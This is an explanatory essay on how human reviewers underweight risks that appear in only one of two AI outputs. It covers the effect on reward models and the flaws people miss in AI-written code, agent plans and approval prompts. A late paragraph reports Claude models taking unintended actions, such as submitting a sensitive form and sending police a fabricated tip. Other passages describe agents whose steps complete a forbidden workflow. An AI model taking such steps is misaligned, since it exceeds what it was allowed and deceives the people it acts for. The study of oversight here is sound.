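*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) used labels that can record this kind of shared failure. Three people compared 100 pairs of AI reasoning and could label a pair "equally good" or "equally bad". They chose "equally bad" for 30, 18 and 30 pairs, and all three gave the same label to 70 pairs. The researchers had chosen a mix of good and bad pairs, so these numbers don't show how often both answers are bad in practice. The "equally bad" label lets a reviewer who spots the untested backup reject both migration plans instead of having to prefer one.

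## How would uneven weighting affect preference labels and the models trained on them?

When a developer fits a reward model to many thousands of preference labels, random mistakes mostly cancel out, but mistakes that reviewers tend to make in the same direction don't. If reviewers regularly give too little weight to a risk that only one output has, the reward model will penalize that risk too little. Training an AI system on the reward model's scores will then do too little to discourage outputs with that risk.

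### What a comparison can reveal

The formula described earlier, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability, is called the Bradley-Terry model. For the two database plans, it gives

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is a plan's score, and a lead of one point always means a 73% chance of winning. Suppose that Plan A's shorter downtime is worth 1 point, its permanent password costs 2 points, and an untested backup costs 3. Then

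r(A) = 1 − 2 − 3 = −4

r(B) = −3

Plan A trails by one point, so reviewers who weigh everything properly should choose it about 27% of the time. The backup doesn't affect this result because it lowers both scores by 3 points, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. The same would be true if it lowered both by 300.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, make the same point about whole datasets. They call a preference measurable only if the answers within a pair differ on it, and they found that which preferences are measurable depends on how developers produce the pairs. In the PRISM dataset, the answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to respond. In the Community Alignment dataset, one model wrote four answers to each request under instructions to express diverse values, and those answers differed more in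 topic. If every migration plan in a dataset leaves the backup untested, collecting more labels won't show how much that omission counts against a plan.

A reward model can still learn the penalty for the untested backup from other pairs. Plan D is the same as Plan A except that it tests the backup, so it scores 3 points higher and should win 95% of the time. A reward model fitted to labels like these can learn to subtract 3 points from any plan with an untested backup, including both of the original two. But Plan A has nothing to compare with the test in Plan D, unless it says that nobody will test the backup. The pairs that let a model learn the penalty for a shared flaw therefore tend to be pairs in which reviewers may give that flaw too little weight.

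### When reviewers discount the password

We can represent that neglect by multiplying the penalty for a nonalignable feature by an attention factor *a* between 0 and 1. A reviewer then chooses Plan A with probability σ(1 − 2a).

| Attention factor for the password | Plan A's lead | Plan A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | +0.4 | 60% |
| 0 | +1 | 73% |

The value 0.3 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured this factor for people reviewing AI outputs. Any value below 0.5 would make Plan A the favorite in this example.

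The wrong plan wins because reviewers weight the differences unevenly. If they gave both the downtime and the password 30% of their proper weight, Plan A would trail by 0.3 points and win 43% of the time, so Plan B would still win more often. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that, in general, equal inattention to everything shrinks the scores but keeps their order. It does make labels less informative, so when attention falls to 30%, developers need roughly eleven times as many labels to learn which of two answers people would prefer on reflection.

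Suppose a reward model is trained on pairs of plans, some differing only in downtime and others only in whether they include the password. The faster plan wins 73% of the downtime comparisons, so the model correctly learns that speed is worth 1 point. The plan with the password should win 12% of the other comparisons, which corresponds to a penalty of 2 points. If reviewers give the password only 0.3 of its proper weight, that plan wins 35% instead, and the model learns a penalty of 0.6 points.

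More labels don't correct this, because training pushes the model's predictions toward the share of reviewers who chose each plan. With 100 labels comparing Plans A and B, the share choosing Plan A will usually fall within ten percentage points of 60%. Collecting 10,000 labels usually narrows that to within one point, but the share stays centered on 60% rather than 27%.

The error also affects cases where reviewers would have judged well. A reviewer gives less weight to the password only when the other plan has nothing like it, but a reward model scores each plan by itself and so subtracts 0.6 points for every permanent password. An AI system trained on those scores would score higher by handing out a password whenever doing so saved more than 0.6 points' worth of downtime.

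Developers can't detect the discount from the labels alone. A password that lowers an output's score by 0.6 points and gets a reviewer's full attention leads to the same choices as one that lowers it by 2 points and gets 30% of that attention. Xing writes that a comparison that splits reviewers evenly is either "hard because close" or "hard because hidden", and proves that what people value can't be separated from what they attend to using their choices alone.

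Common ways of cleaning data could make this worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, had AI judges score answers from 0 to 9, and got the best training results from pairs whose scores differed by 2 or 3 points. A developer who applied a similar rule to human scores would throw out near ties, including some where a reviewer rated two plans about equally only because they hardly noticed the password.

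Asking people about their reasons can recover some of the missing information. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. We assume the student wanted small classes, but a standard preference model could equally attribute the choice to alphabetical order. In experiments on moral dilemmas (450 people) and movies (449 people), they showed participants what each choice seemed to reveal about them and let them correct it. Those corrections improved predictions of other choices. A reviewer who had just picked Plan A might well object to the statement "You don't mind giving outsiders permanent access", and the objection would show that the reviewer had underweighted that access, which can't be seen from the label alone.

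### Why one score can't fit every pair

In some pairs, the password will be an alignable difference, because both plans will discuss outside access and one will state that it grants none. Suppose reviewers deduct the full 2 points for the password in those pairs and 0.6 points in the rest. The reward model must still apply a single deduction, because its input doesn't include the plan that the reviewer used for comparison.

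| Share of pairs in which the password is alignable | Cost the reward model learns |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.70 |
| 50% | 1.17 |
| 90% | 1.79 |
| 100% | 2.00 |

These figures assume that the plans in each pair differ only in the password. Two companies whose reviewers have identical values could train reward models that penalize a permanent password differently, just because the outputs in one company's pairs discuss access more often. Developers can reduce the effect of uneven weighting without changing how reviewers think by collecting more pairs in which both outputs address the risk.

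A preference cycle is harder to accommodate. Among the health clubs that Kivetz and Simonson described, most people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce that, because the three leads have to add up to zero:

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0

A reward model fitted to equal numbers of these three comparisons would give the clubs nearly the same score. It would predict almost no preference (49%, 48% and 53%), even though in each pair, about two thirds of people chose the same club. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, traces cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons, as happened with the clubs.

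Uneven attention can put scores in the wrong order even when most reviewers are right about every pair. In an example of Xing's, answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. The difference between B and C is easy to notice, and the other differences are not. On one version of the numbers, 100 reviewers compare each pair:

| Comparison | Votes for the better answer | Votes for the worse answer |
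|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 40 |
| A against C | 60 | 40 |
| B against C | 88 | 12 |

Answer A wins both of its comparisons but gets only 120 votes, while B gets 128 because of its easy win over C. When every pair gets the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by total votes, so it puts B first.

Xing also found cycles larger than chance would produce in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models. Uneven attention could explain these cycles, but so could combining votes from different people on different requests, because a group can have circular preferences even if none of its members does.

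### What human labels reward

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate the quality of AI outputs and another to mark specific errors. The crowdworkers saw two outputs at a time but judged each on its own. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make some answers assertive and others hesitant, and checked a sample for errors themselves. Crowdworkers overlooked more factual errors in the assertive answers. They also marked more factual errors in hesitant answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer there. Perceived assertiveness correlated with perceived quality at 0.68.

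The models in that study are old, but the problem it found doesn't depend on how good the models are. An error can barely affect a rating because the reviewer either missed it or saw it and didn't mind. A reward model can't distinguish these cases, and either could produce the factor of 0.3 in the example above. The study didn't examine whether an error had a counterpart in the other answer, so it shows that tone can hide mistakes but not that alignment is the reason.

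Similarity between outputs matters too. Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, measured how easily two models' outputs can be told apart, which they call separability. They have each model answer the same request several times. Separability is the similarity among the more consistent model's answers, minus the similarity between the two models' answers. If the more consistent model's summaries of an article have an average similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.7 to the other model's summaries, separability is 0.2.

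Thirty people then judged five pairs of summaries for each text, which gave 600 sets of ratings. Ghosh and colleagues counted a set as inconsistent if the person preferred one model in some pairs and the other model in others. Most sets were inconsistent when separability was 0.2 or less, and the proportion fell as separability rose. On 100 news articles, people picked the same model in every pair only 46% of the time.

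Similar things give people more alignable differences, but these results don't show that such differences make labels unreliable. A reviewer with perfectly stable values could also be inconsistent by this measure. If two models each include a permanent password in about half their plans, a reviewer who always rejects the password will keep switching which model they prefer. Also, separability measures how alike the texts are overall, not whether any particular difference has a counterpart.

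More recently, Movva and colleagues looked for the features that predict which answer wins in seven datasets. They used a program to find recurring differences between answers and an AI model to describe them. In the Chatbot Arena data, answers with headings, lists and bold text won 19 percentage points more often than others of the same length. Answers that refused the request won 31 points less often, though many of them correctly refused harmful requests. Annotators for another dataset, HH-RLHF, instead marked down answers that went along with violent or illegal requests.

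Movva and colleagues also showed that correcting existing labels can fix a problem that collecting more labels can't. A small reward model trained on the Arena votes scored only 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. After they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that most strongly showed the preference against refusals, the score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other tests. This worked because they knew which feature to look for. A risk that reviewers never notice might not show up in an analysis of their preferences.

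Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website similar to Chatbot Arena. Answers were more likely to win if they had more bold text, were longer or used more varied vocabulary, even after accounting for the model that wrote them and the other measured features. The effects are modest. Between otherwise equal answers, one with a standard deviation more bold text would win about 53% of the time.

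A reward model can exaggerate such preferences. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), if many winning answers are detailed or polite, the model may reward detail and politeness even where they are irrelevant. In mathematics, for instance, it may rely on how detailed a solution is because it has difficulty learning to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

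### Do these features win because every answer has them?

Every answer has a length, layout and tone, so differences in these are alignable. A false claim or a dangerous step often appears in only one answer. Alignment could therefore be why presentation affects reviewers' preferences so much, but there are several simpler possible explanations.

A difference that appears in nearly every pair can help predict many votes even if people care little about it. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) separately measures how often a trait differs within a pair and how well it agrees with people's choices, beyond chance, then multiplies the two. The product, called strength, runs from −1 to 1. A trait could reach a strength of 0.10 by differing in 90% of pairs with an agreement of about 0.11, or by differing in 20% with an agreement of 0.5.

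On Chatbot Arena data, strength was 0.17 for structured formatting, 0.16 for length, 0.11 for factual correctness, 0.10 for confidence and only −0.05 for refusals. Yet refusing had the largest effect that Movva and colleagues found on votes from the same site. The two studies used different samples and methods, but the contrast makes sense if refusals are rare and matter a lot when they occur. The same could be true of serious risks, so a low rank among winning features doesn't prove that reviewers neglect such risks.

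Reviewers may also prefer longer, formatted answers because length and formatting make answers better. Zilinskas and colleagues found that extra length helped much more in comparisons between short answers than between long ones, as we would expect if longer answers are often more complete. When they adjusted the models' rankings for formatting, the new rankings agreed slightly less with each of the seven capability tests they checked, though each difference could be due to chance. If bold text and lists only distracted reviewers, removing their influence should have made the rankings agree more with the tests.

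Ease of judging is the closest alternative to alignment as an explanation for uneven weighting. A reader can see at a glance which answer is longer, but may need half an hour to check a claim. Findeis and colleagues found that experts favored length and formatting somewhat less than non-experts did. Either explanation would fit this result, because experts can check claims more easily and also tend to give nonalignable differences more weight, as Nam and colleagues found with consumers.

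The French votes offer a better clue, because they include both quick exchanges and longer conversations.

| Increase in the odds of winning, per standard deviation | Vote after one question | Vote after several questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 15.8% | 3.1% |
| Headings | 8.6% | 3.5% |
| Length | 10.9% | 7.7% |
| Vocabulary variety | 16.2% | 13.7% |

Bold text is as alignable after five questions as after one, but it counted for much less after five, so alignability alone can't explain its influence. Its visibility might, if people rely on bold text until they have read enough to judge the models in other ways. But ease of judging doesn't fully explain the table either. Varied vocabulary mattered at least as much as bold text, though few readers could say which of two answers has more of it. Neither comparison is conclusive, because users choose whether to continue a conversation,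 and varied vocabulary may accompany more specific content.

One result in the Community Alignment data appears to contradict the idea that people neglect unmatched features. Answers that emphasized sustainability won 34 percentage points less often, and Movva and colleagues think this happened because sustainability had little to do with what users had asked. The result is a counterexample only if the other answers had no comparable emphasis, because people would then have penalized a nonalignable feature heavily. If those answers stressed luxury or low prices instead, the difference was alignable.

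Researchers could use existing votes to study a single feature, such as an invented source. They could select the pairs in which only one answer invents a source, then separate those where the other answer cites a real source from those where it cites nothing. If alignment matters, the answers with invented sources should lose more votes in the first group. However, a real source also helps an answer win, so researchers would have to estimate its effect from other pairs. They would also need votes from people, since *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) reports that all seven AI judges it tested on Chatbot Arena data differed from humans in how their verdicts related to length.

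An experiment would be more convincing. Zilinskas and colleagues call for one that varies presentation but not content, which would show whether bold text itself attracts votes. To test alignment, researchers could instead reuse the design suggested earlier for recall, show Plan A beside either Plan B or Plan C, and record which plan reviewers choose. Suppose Plan C takes six hours, like Plan B, and its temporary password subtracts 0.5 points.

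| Share choosing Plan A | Against Plan B (no password) | Against Plan C (temporary password) |
|---|---|---|
| Password at full weight | 27% | 38% |
| Password at 30% weight when it has no counterpart | 60% | 38% |

Having no password is safer than having a temporary one, so Plan A should do worse against Plan B than against a plan with a temporary password. If it did better against Plan B, reviewers would be discounting the permanent password when the other plan had no password to compare it with. How often passwords appear in other plans couldn't explain that result.

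Ease of judging could still explain why reviewers might choose Plan A more often against Plan B, because Plan C shows an inexperienced reviewer that the monitoring tool doesn't need permanent access. To test this, the researchers would tell half the reviewers, before they saw any plan, what an administrator password gives access to and that a temporary one would be enough. If those reviewers still chose Plan A more often against Plan B, alignment would be the more likely cause. If they didn't, the result would be harder to interpret. The explanation might have made the password easier to judge, or it might have made the difference alignable by leading reviewers to look for access in both plans.

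## What do reviewers of AI-written code and plans overlook?

A programmer checking AI-written code often has only one output to judge, and compares it with the existing program by reading a diff. In experiments on this kind of review, people missed many serious faults, though the lack of a second output to compare is only one of several possible reasons.

### How a diff matches lines

Suppose an online shop asks an AI assistant to stop its refunds from timing out. The old program has three lines:

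```
def refund(order, amount):
    wait = 30
    send_payment(order.card, amount, wait)
```

The assistant returns seven lines, one of them blank:

```
def refund(order, amount):
    wait = 60
    send_payment(order.card, amount, wait)
    log_refund(order)

def log_refund(order):
    write_log(order.email)
```

The standard method is to find the longest sequence of lines that both versions contain in the same order, even if other lines come between them. Any other line in the old version counts as a deletion, and any other line in the new version counts as an addition. If L(i, j) is the length of the longest such sequence in the first i old lines and the first j new lines, then

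L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1, if old line i and new line j are identical

L(i, j) = the larger of L(i − 1, j) and L(i, j − 1), if they are not

and L is 0 when i or j is 0. Working up from the smallest values gives L(3, 7) = 2. Retracing the steps shows that the two shared lines are the first and third. That leaves one old line and five new ones, so the diff looks like this:

```
  def refund(order, amount):
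-     wait = 30
+     wait = 60
      send_payment(order.card, amount, wait)
+     log_refund(order)
+
+ def log_refund(order):
+     write_log(order.email)
```

The method finds a deletion and an addition between the same two shared lines, but it doesn't match 30 with 60. The reviewer sees the two changes together and works out that one replaced the other. If the assistant had rewritten the whole function in a different style, few lines would match, and the reviewer would have to find the two waiting times in separate blocks of code.

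The new function for logging email addresses has no counterpart in the old program, but the diff marks it with plus signs, just as it marks the new waiting time. Students comparing a hotel with a motel had no such marks, so a diff may partly make up for people's tendency to overlook features without a counterpart.

Neither version checks the refund amount, so an employee could refund more than the customer paid. No line in the diff shows that this check is missing. If the old program had included the check and the assistant had removed it, the diff would show the deleted line with a minus sign.

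A reviewer sometimes has to choose between two changes, such as when two assistants attempt the same task. Suppose the second assistant's version waits 90 seconds and logs nothing. A reviewer who sees only the first version has to decide whether it is good enough to replace the old program. A reviewer who sees both is likely to start by comparing the first version's 60-second wait with the second's 90, and may accept the better of two bad changes. The email log has no counterpart in the old program or the second version, and nothing reminds either reviewer of the missing check.

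### What programmers miss in a single change

Programmers often fail to notice a missing check, even when they are looking at the code that needs it. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) gave 146 people, most of them software developers, about 140 lines of code for managing employees' vacations, without telling them that the study was about security.

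For 80 of the participants, the code inserted an employee number into a database command without checking it, so an attacker could type part of a command instead, a well-known attack called SQL injection. For the other 66, the code accepted a quantity without checking its limits, so a user could benefit by entering a negative number. After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what or where it was, and let them look again.

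| | SQL injection | Unchecked quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Carelessness can't explain the gap between the two groups, because the group with the unchecked quantity found an ordinary logic error in the code slightly more often than the other group did (56% against 49%).

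Both vulnerabilities come from a missing check, but with SQL injection, reviewers can also see a command assembled from whatever the user typed. One participant called it "literally school example of SQL Injection". One explanation, based on structural alignment, is that programmers who remember the textbook example can match the code to it and notice that the safeguard is missing. But they may simply have learned that such commands are dangerous, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

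The effect of the warning is easier to interpret. Of the 80 people who had missed their vulnerability, 20 found it after the warning, even though the warning gave them nothing new to compare the code with. Several said they had been looking for other kinds of problems the first time.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested how much it matters what reviewers are looking for. They gave 150 people 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. If the database reported an error, the code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break. Some reviewers got no special instructions, and the rest were told to look for security problems. Two of the instructed groups also got a checklist. One group's had 22 questions based on a widely used security guide, and the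 other's had seven questions that covered only issues relevant to this code.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with seven questions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The line that logs the password resembles the email log in the refund example. Every reviewer had the password line on screen, but only one of the 33 without special instructions noticed the problem. That person worked at a bank that sent its staff warnings about card numbers in logs. Showing reviewers an unmatched line is therefore not enough to make them see that it is dangerous.

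Asking reviewers to look for security problems made a large difference, even though the request gave them nothing to compare the code with. Many of the misses therefore probably happened because nobody had asked about security. A defender of the alignment account could reply that the request changed how reviewers represented the code. Someone thinking about security may expect a log to contain no passwords, and can then compare the code with that expectation.

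The checklists test that reply somewhat better, because a question about weak algorithms tells the reviewer what to compare the code with. If the main obstacle were having nothing to compare the code with, the questions should have helped more than the request alone, but they didn't clearly do so. However, each group had about 40 people, so the study could easily have missed an improvement of ten percentage points. A few participants also ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing their review.

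Reviewers miss other problems because they lack knowledge. One reviewer who had a checklist judged MD5 to be a good choice, then wrote, "I wasn't aware that MD5 was this vulnerable". The reviewer had seen the algorithm's name but couldn't tell that it was a poor choice, which is a problem of evaluability. Seeing a second program that used a modern algorithm might have raised a doubt, but so might searching for "MD5".

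Where a fault appears also affects whether reviewers notice it. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people to review a change spread over five files. The first and last files each contained a bug, and the researchers swapped the two files for about half the participants. One bug was a discount rule that left out customers at membership level 2. When its file came first, 34 of 56 people found it (61%), but when it came last, 18 of 50 did (36%). For the other bug, a missing command that led to the wrong shipping charge, the figures were 52% and 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, the first file was visible on people's screens for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1.

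Alignability can't explain the effect of position, because the discount rule was the same in both orders. Fatigue or fading attention is a more likely cause. Most participants thought position had made no difference to them, so reviewers probably won't reliably correct for its effect. Popular review tools list files alphabetically, so an AI assistant's choice of file name could affect whether anyone notices a risk.

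Fregnan and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Across 219,476 proposed changes to 138 open-source projects, files later in the order received fewer comments, even after accounting for edit size. Comments don't always identify bugs, so *Does Order Matter?* (2026) examines whether a file's position is associated with later bug fixes.

### When an AI wrote the code

The researchers wrote the code for all three experiments themselves. Programmers might read AI-written code differently, especially if they trust it too much. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that developers skip critical review of such code and rate it as more secure than human-written code, despite evidence to the contrary. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which people with AI assistants wrote less secure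 code than people without them and often rated their insecure solutions as secure. The participants were writing code, not reviewing a finished change, and their assistants were much weaker than today's.

Reviewers who trust an assistant could miss a risk before they compare anything. A programmer who accepts the refund change because the assistant is usually right may never read the new function, and then it doesn't matter whether the function has a counterpart.

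*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a different problem. An AI agent made by Lovable, a service that builds apps from written descriptions, wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked. Nobody noticed, and the check ended up in more than 170 apps. A reviewer who looked only for whether an app had an access check would have missed the error. Comparing the faulty check with a working one from another app would have helped only if the reviewer had looked at what each one did. The people who built these apps may also never have read the code.

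### What users let pass in an agent's plan

Users still trust bad plans, even though plans are easier to read than code. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent based on GPT-3.5, an early model, for six everyday tasks such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. Three of the agent's plans were correct and three were flawed. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan to produce the right result. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

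Another 121 participants could edit the plans before the agent carried them out, and 104 of them changed at least one. One flawed plan put two currency transactions in a single step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it would skip one of them. Nobody who had to accept this plan got the right result, and only 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. Editing made the correct plans worse on average, lowering their quality from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

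Participants deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times. Unlike deleting a step, adding one requires people to think of something that isn't already on the page. If users edit safety-critical plans in the same way, they may be more likely to remove a dangerous step than to add a missing safeguard. The counts are weak evidence for this, because the plans already covered most of what each task required, leaving little reason to add steps.

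In another task, the agent often chose a travel itinerary that conflicted with the user's request. This difference was alignable because the user could compare the itinerary with the request, but that helps little if the user doesn't reread the request. Participants who approved each action as the agent worked got the right result in 22% to 23% of cases, compared with 3% to 6% for those who let it run automatically. Checking therefore helped, but those who checked still got the wrong result more than three quarters of the time.

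Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, came closer to comparing missing steps with other flaws. They asked 214 people to judge AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. One plan contained a wrong step, another left out an essential step and a third included needless steps. But each flaw appeared in a different task, so the study can't show which kind is hardest to notice, as the researchers acknowledge. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same task and varying only the flaw.

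The study mainly tested prompts that make people think about a plan. One prompt asked what the AI had assumed in choosing a particular step, and another asked what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. People asked about assumptions accepted flawed plans less often than those asked the what-if question, but neither group differed reliably from people who got no prompt. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, the researchers found that the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than people without a prompt, so the benefit is doubtful. Both prompts also start from a step in the plan, so they are unlikely to help someone notice a missing step.

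People can also miss assumptions that an agent makes while it works. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the 12 attempts, the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three found the right answer. Only two of the 12 noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington State, which affects the price.

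The child's price is wrong, and people could check it against the aquarium's website. The assumption about residence is harder to notice because the agent's answer looks complete without residents' prices. Seeing two answers side by side, one with residents' prices and one without, would make the difference alignable. If both answers relied on the same assumption, comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

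In a second study, also with 12 people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested different summaries of an agent's finished work. People recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the format may not explain the whole gap. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. Similarly, some users in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) overlooked an agent's first mistake because they expected it to correct itself later.

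### What an approval prompt leaves out

Many agents ask for permission before each important action instead of presenting a whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that agents sometimes show a diff before editing a file, but that most approval prompts in use show a single raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. A user who sees only that command has nothing to compare it with, because any harmful code is in a file that the prompt doesn't show.

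*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem that builds up over several steps. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file's name looks harmless, so the request seems fine by itself.

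Hossain and colleagues tested which information helps by giving each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt and asking them to approve or deny 12 actions, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
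| The details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With the restriction and the log, the reviewer can compare what the user allowed with what the agent is about to send, so "totals only" and "full invoice rows" form an alignable difference. But people with the shorter prompts lacked facts they needed, so the improvement could come from having more information rather than from alignment.

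The last two prompts are a better comparison because they contained the same facts. The final prompt stated that the agent had built the file from full invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor, which people otherwise had to piece together from the log. This let people compare the action directly with the restriction, but it also saved them effort. The final prompt's apparent benefit may be due to chance, since the adjusted results are compatible with anything from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each prompt.

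These volunteers made 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, while people who use agents at work may face hundreds of prompts in a session. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. When users approve a risk because they have stopped reading, a better comparison can't help them, and their approval isn't evidence about alignability.

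### If an agent offered Plan A and Plan B

Participants in these studies judged one plan or one action at a time, so the results don't show how people choose between an agent's alternatives. The need may be real, since one of the participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked for the agent to compare options automatically. For the database migration, an agent could do this with a diff from Plan A to Plan B:

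```
  Copy the database to the new server.
- Keep the website offline for 2 hours.
+ Keep the website offline for 6 hours.
  Switch the website to the new server.
- Give the monitoring tool a permanent administrator password.
```

Structural alignment predicts that users who read the two plans as ordinary text will notice the downtime more readily than the password. The diff marks both, so it should narrow that gap, but it may do less to change how much weight users give the password. The untested backup doesn't appear in the diff. If users edit plans as the participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* did, they will delete the password more readily than add a backup test.

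A restriction the user wrote earlier could serve as the missing counterpart to the password. If the user had told the agent that no outside company may keep access to the data, an approval screen could show that sentence next to the password. The conflict would then be visible on the screen, even though Plan B never mentions access.

Researchers could test this by showing people Plan A, either alone or beside Plan B and with or without the restriction, and asking for their objections before they decide. If people overlook the password because it has no counterpart, adding Plan B should reduce objections to it mainly when the restriction is absent. But the restriction would also remind people to think about security, and a reminder alone made a large difference to the programmers Braz and colleagues tested. Another group should therefore see both plans with a general request to look for security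 problems instead of the restriction. If that group objected to the password as often as the group that saw both plans and the restriction, the reminder would be enough to explain the improvement.

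## Which hidden risks are nonalignable differences, and which are hidden in other ways?

The two migration plans contain two kinds of hidden risk: a password that only one plan mentions, and a backup test that neither mentions. Extending the example gives three more. Suppose Plan B's copying script leaves an unencrypted copy of the whole database on a shared disk, and the plan doesn't mention this. Suppose both plans delete the old database as soon as the copying ends, which leaves nothing to go back to if the new copy is damaged. Finally, suppose a reviewer compares Plan A with Plan C, whose password is temporary, but the password is described as "continuous monitoring access" in Plan A and "one-day monitoring access" in Plan C.

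| How the risk escapes notice | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| One plan states it, and the other has no counterpart | The permanent password | Marking every unmatched step, or showing a plan with a temporary password |
| One plan involves it but doesn't state it | The leftover copy of the database | Reading the script, or running it on test data |
| Both plans state it | Deleting the old database at once | Judging each plan against a standard, or showing a plan that keeps the old database for a week |
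| Both plans lack a safeguard | The untested backup | Anything that brings backup tests to mind |
| Both plans state it, in words that make it look harmless | "Continuous monitoring access" | Explaining what each kind of access allows |

Research on alignability applies directly only to the password, the one risk that a reviewer can read in one plan and match with nothing in the other. It applies less directly to the two risks that both plans state. Both plans include the deletions, so a reviewer who only has to choose between the plans can ignore them. The plans' two kinds of monitoring access can be matched with each other, so the difference between them should stand out. But "continuous" sounds better than "one-day", so a reviewer may count the difference in Plan A's favor, and extra attention to it would make that mistake worse.

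The theory doesn't cover the leftover copy or the untested backup, because people can only match what they have in mind. Comparing the two texts won't reveal the leftover copy, since neither mentions it. If Plan B's text had mentioned it, it would be an ordinary nonalignable difference, like the password. So anyone investigating why reviewers missed a risk should first check whether the output stated it.

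AI systems sometimes take steps that their task doesn't call for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models submitted a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), one model sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, writing, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. A reviewer comparing two plans beforehand could have caught such a step only if one of the plans had included it.

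### Would a reviewer assume the missing test?

Sometimes only one plan has the safeguard. Plan D tests the backup by restoring it on a spare machine before the move, while Plan A doesn't mention testing the backup. A reviewer could notice that Plan A has no test, or could assume that it includes one.

Structural alignment is a reason to expect the second reaction, because the test could carry over to Plan A as a candidate inference. In Plan D, the test makes it safe to start copying, because the company can undo a failed copy. The same database is copied in the same way in Plan A, so the test fits Plan A just as well.

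An assumption like this would hide a real difference between the plans. In the earlier scoring example, an untested backup lowered a plan's score by 3 points, so Plan D should beat Plan A 95% of the time. If the reviewer thinks there is an even chance that Plan A also tests its backup, Plan D's expected lead falls to 1.5 points and Plan D wins 82% of the time. A reviewer who is certain that both plans include the test will have no reason to prefer either.

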